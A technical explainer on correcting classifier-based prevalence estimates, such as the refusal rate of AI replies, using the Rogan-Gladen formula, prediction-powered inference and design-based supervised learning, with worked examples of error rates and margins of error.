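A classifier with many errors can still yield a correct overall rate if the team knows how often it makes each kind of error. The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 and widely used in epidemiology, reverses the equation for the reported rate. Let R be the reported rate, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the true rate:

R = rπ + f(1 − π) = f + (r − f)π

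Solving for π gives:

π = (R − f) / (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula requires r to be greater than f, so the classifier must do better than guessing.

ProtectAI's refusal classifier illustrates how much the choice of error rates matters. On natong19's test set, its recall was 22.9% and its false-alarm rate 0.28%. If 10% of a new body of similar replies were refusals, it would report:

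R = 0.229 × 0.10 + 0.0028 × 0.90 ≈ 0.0254

The reported rate is about 2.5%, a quarter of the true one. The team could then correct it with error rates from either domain:

| Error rates used | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Target domain (22.9% and 0.28%) | (0.0254 − 0.0028) / (0.229 − 0.0028) | 10% |
| Source domain (98.1% and 1.03%) | (0.0254 − 0.0103) / (0.981 − 0.0103) | 1.6% |

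Correcting the estimate with the target domain's error rates gives the true figure of 10%. Using the source domain's rates instead gives an estimate further from 10% than the uncorrected figure, and calling it "corrected" would make it look more trustworthy.

The formula assumes the error rates are the same in the labelled sample and the full text, but the base rate can differ. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the formula remains unbiased when only the base rate changes (pure prior shift). A team can therefore measure r and f on a sample with extra refusals, provided they are typical of refusals in the target text.

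### Where the correction breaks down

A corrected rate inherits the uncertainty in r and f. When the classifier has labelled a very large body of text, the standard error from Lee and colleagues is approximately:

√[(1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)

m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-refusals and refusals that people have labelled. Dividing by r − f, a quantity known as Youden's J, magnifies every error. ProtectAI's classifier has a J of 0.226 on the target text, so raising its false-alarm rate by 0.1 points would shift the corrected rate by about 0.4 points.

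If people label 1,000 random replies and 100 of them are refusals, the correction for this classifier gives a refusal rate of 10% plus or minus 3.9 points, while the human labels alone give the same rate plus or minus 1.9 points. The team would do better to report the rate from the hand-labelled sample.

Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a classifier must be for a correction to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. If the true rate is 10% and recall equals specificity (1 − f), both must exceed about 93%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at that task. The simulation study *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) found that this type of correction gave the longest intervals of the methods it compared, and that more accurate classifiers shortened them.

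The formula can also give a negative rate, when R is lower than f. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction on a classifier that judged whether two review comments were similar. The classifier's recall was 61 of 70, and it wrongly judged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The paper therefore set the corrected rate to zero whenever the reported rate was below 3.2%. But 3 false alarms among 94 pairs are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%, so the right cut-off is uncertain.

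A reported rate of zero is uninformative if the classifier's recall is unknown or very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies LLM judges of customer-service agents, concludes that such a result can't put an upper bound on the true rate without independent human labels. It also warns that recall measured on sentences can't be used to correct a rate measured on whole replies.

Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another's answers is especially risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used LLM judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When the two models shared error rates in this subject, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model before deciding whether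 to share error rates.

Even error rates measured separately for each prompt may be too uncertain to use. Crayton used error rates from 48 replies per prompt to correct an 11.3-point difference between two prompts. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Directly labelling both sets of replies gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

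### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines machine labels for all the text with human labels for a random part of it. For a simple rate, the estimate is:

machine rate on all texts + (human rate − machine rate, both on the hand-labelled sample)

Suppose a classifier flags 2.5% of 50,000 replies as refusals. In a random sample of 1,000 of those replies, people label 10.6% as refusals and the classifier flags 2.7%. The PPI estimate of the refusal rate is 2.5% + (10.6% − 2.7%), or 10.4%. This is slightly lower than the human figure because the classifier flagged a larger share of the sample than of the whole collection, which suggests that refusals were slightly overrepresented in the sample.

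A refinement called PPI++ multiplies this adjustment by a number, λ, chosen to reduce uncertainty. The estimate is the human rate plus λ times the machine rate on all texts minus the machine rate on the sample, with the subtraction done first. If the classifier is useless, λ can be close to zero, which makes the estimate almost the same as the human rate. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better than Rogan-Gladen when judges were poor.

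The next table compares margins of error, assuming a true rate of 10%, 1,000 random human labels and a very large number of machine labels.

| Classifier | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | Basic PPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 22.9%, false alarms 0.28% | ±1.9 points | ±3.9 points | ±1.7 points |
| Recall 90%, false alarms 1% | ±1.9 points | ±0.9 points | ±0.9 points |

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) improves the estimate only slightly with the poor classifier, but doesn't make it worse here. With the good classifier, 1,000 human labels give a more precise estimate than 4,000 would alone.

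PPI's main assumption is that the classifier's average error is the same in the hand-labelled sample as in the full text. This holds, apart from chance variation, if the sample is drawn at random from the full text. It usually fails for labels from an earlier study, because a different base rate changes the average error even if r and f stay the same. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to some forms of covariate shift. The extended method can also estimate recall and the false-alarm rate.

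### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) allows people to label some kinds of text more often than others. The researcher must know each text's chance of selection, and every text must have some chance. For each text, DSL calculates an adjusted label:

ỹ = g + (s / q)(y − g)

- g is a prediction of the human label, from a model that uses the machine label and any other known features.
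- s is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 if not.
- q is the text's chance of selection.
- y is the human label, where there is one.

In the earlier stratified sample, people labelled 800 of the 98,000 unflagged replies, so each labelled reply represents 122.5 replies (1/q). If g is too low, at 0.5% instead of 1%, its predictions add up to 490 refusals. But people found eight refusals in the sample, four more than g predicted, which adds 4 × 122.5 = 490. The total is 980, the same as before. The correction works even when g is wrong because each reply's chance of being selected is known.

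DSL and PPI can also estimate relationships, such as whether hedging increases with the length of the prompt. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on relationships of this kind in four datasets, using machine labels from BERT and three large language models. It measured how close each method's estimates came to those from human labels for every text.

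PPI was closer than human labels alone at every sample size. DSL was closer still on average, but on one misinformation dataset it did worse than both PPI and human labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They used at least 200 human labels because both methods became unstable with fewer. A team that wants to correct its results should therefore plan to collect several hundred labels from the target text, and more if the class is rare.

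Both methods rely on the human labels being correct. If annotators count disclaimers as refusals, the corrected refusal rate will include disclaimers, no matter how many labels the team collects.
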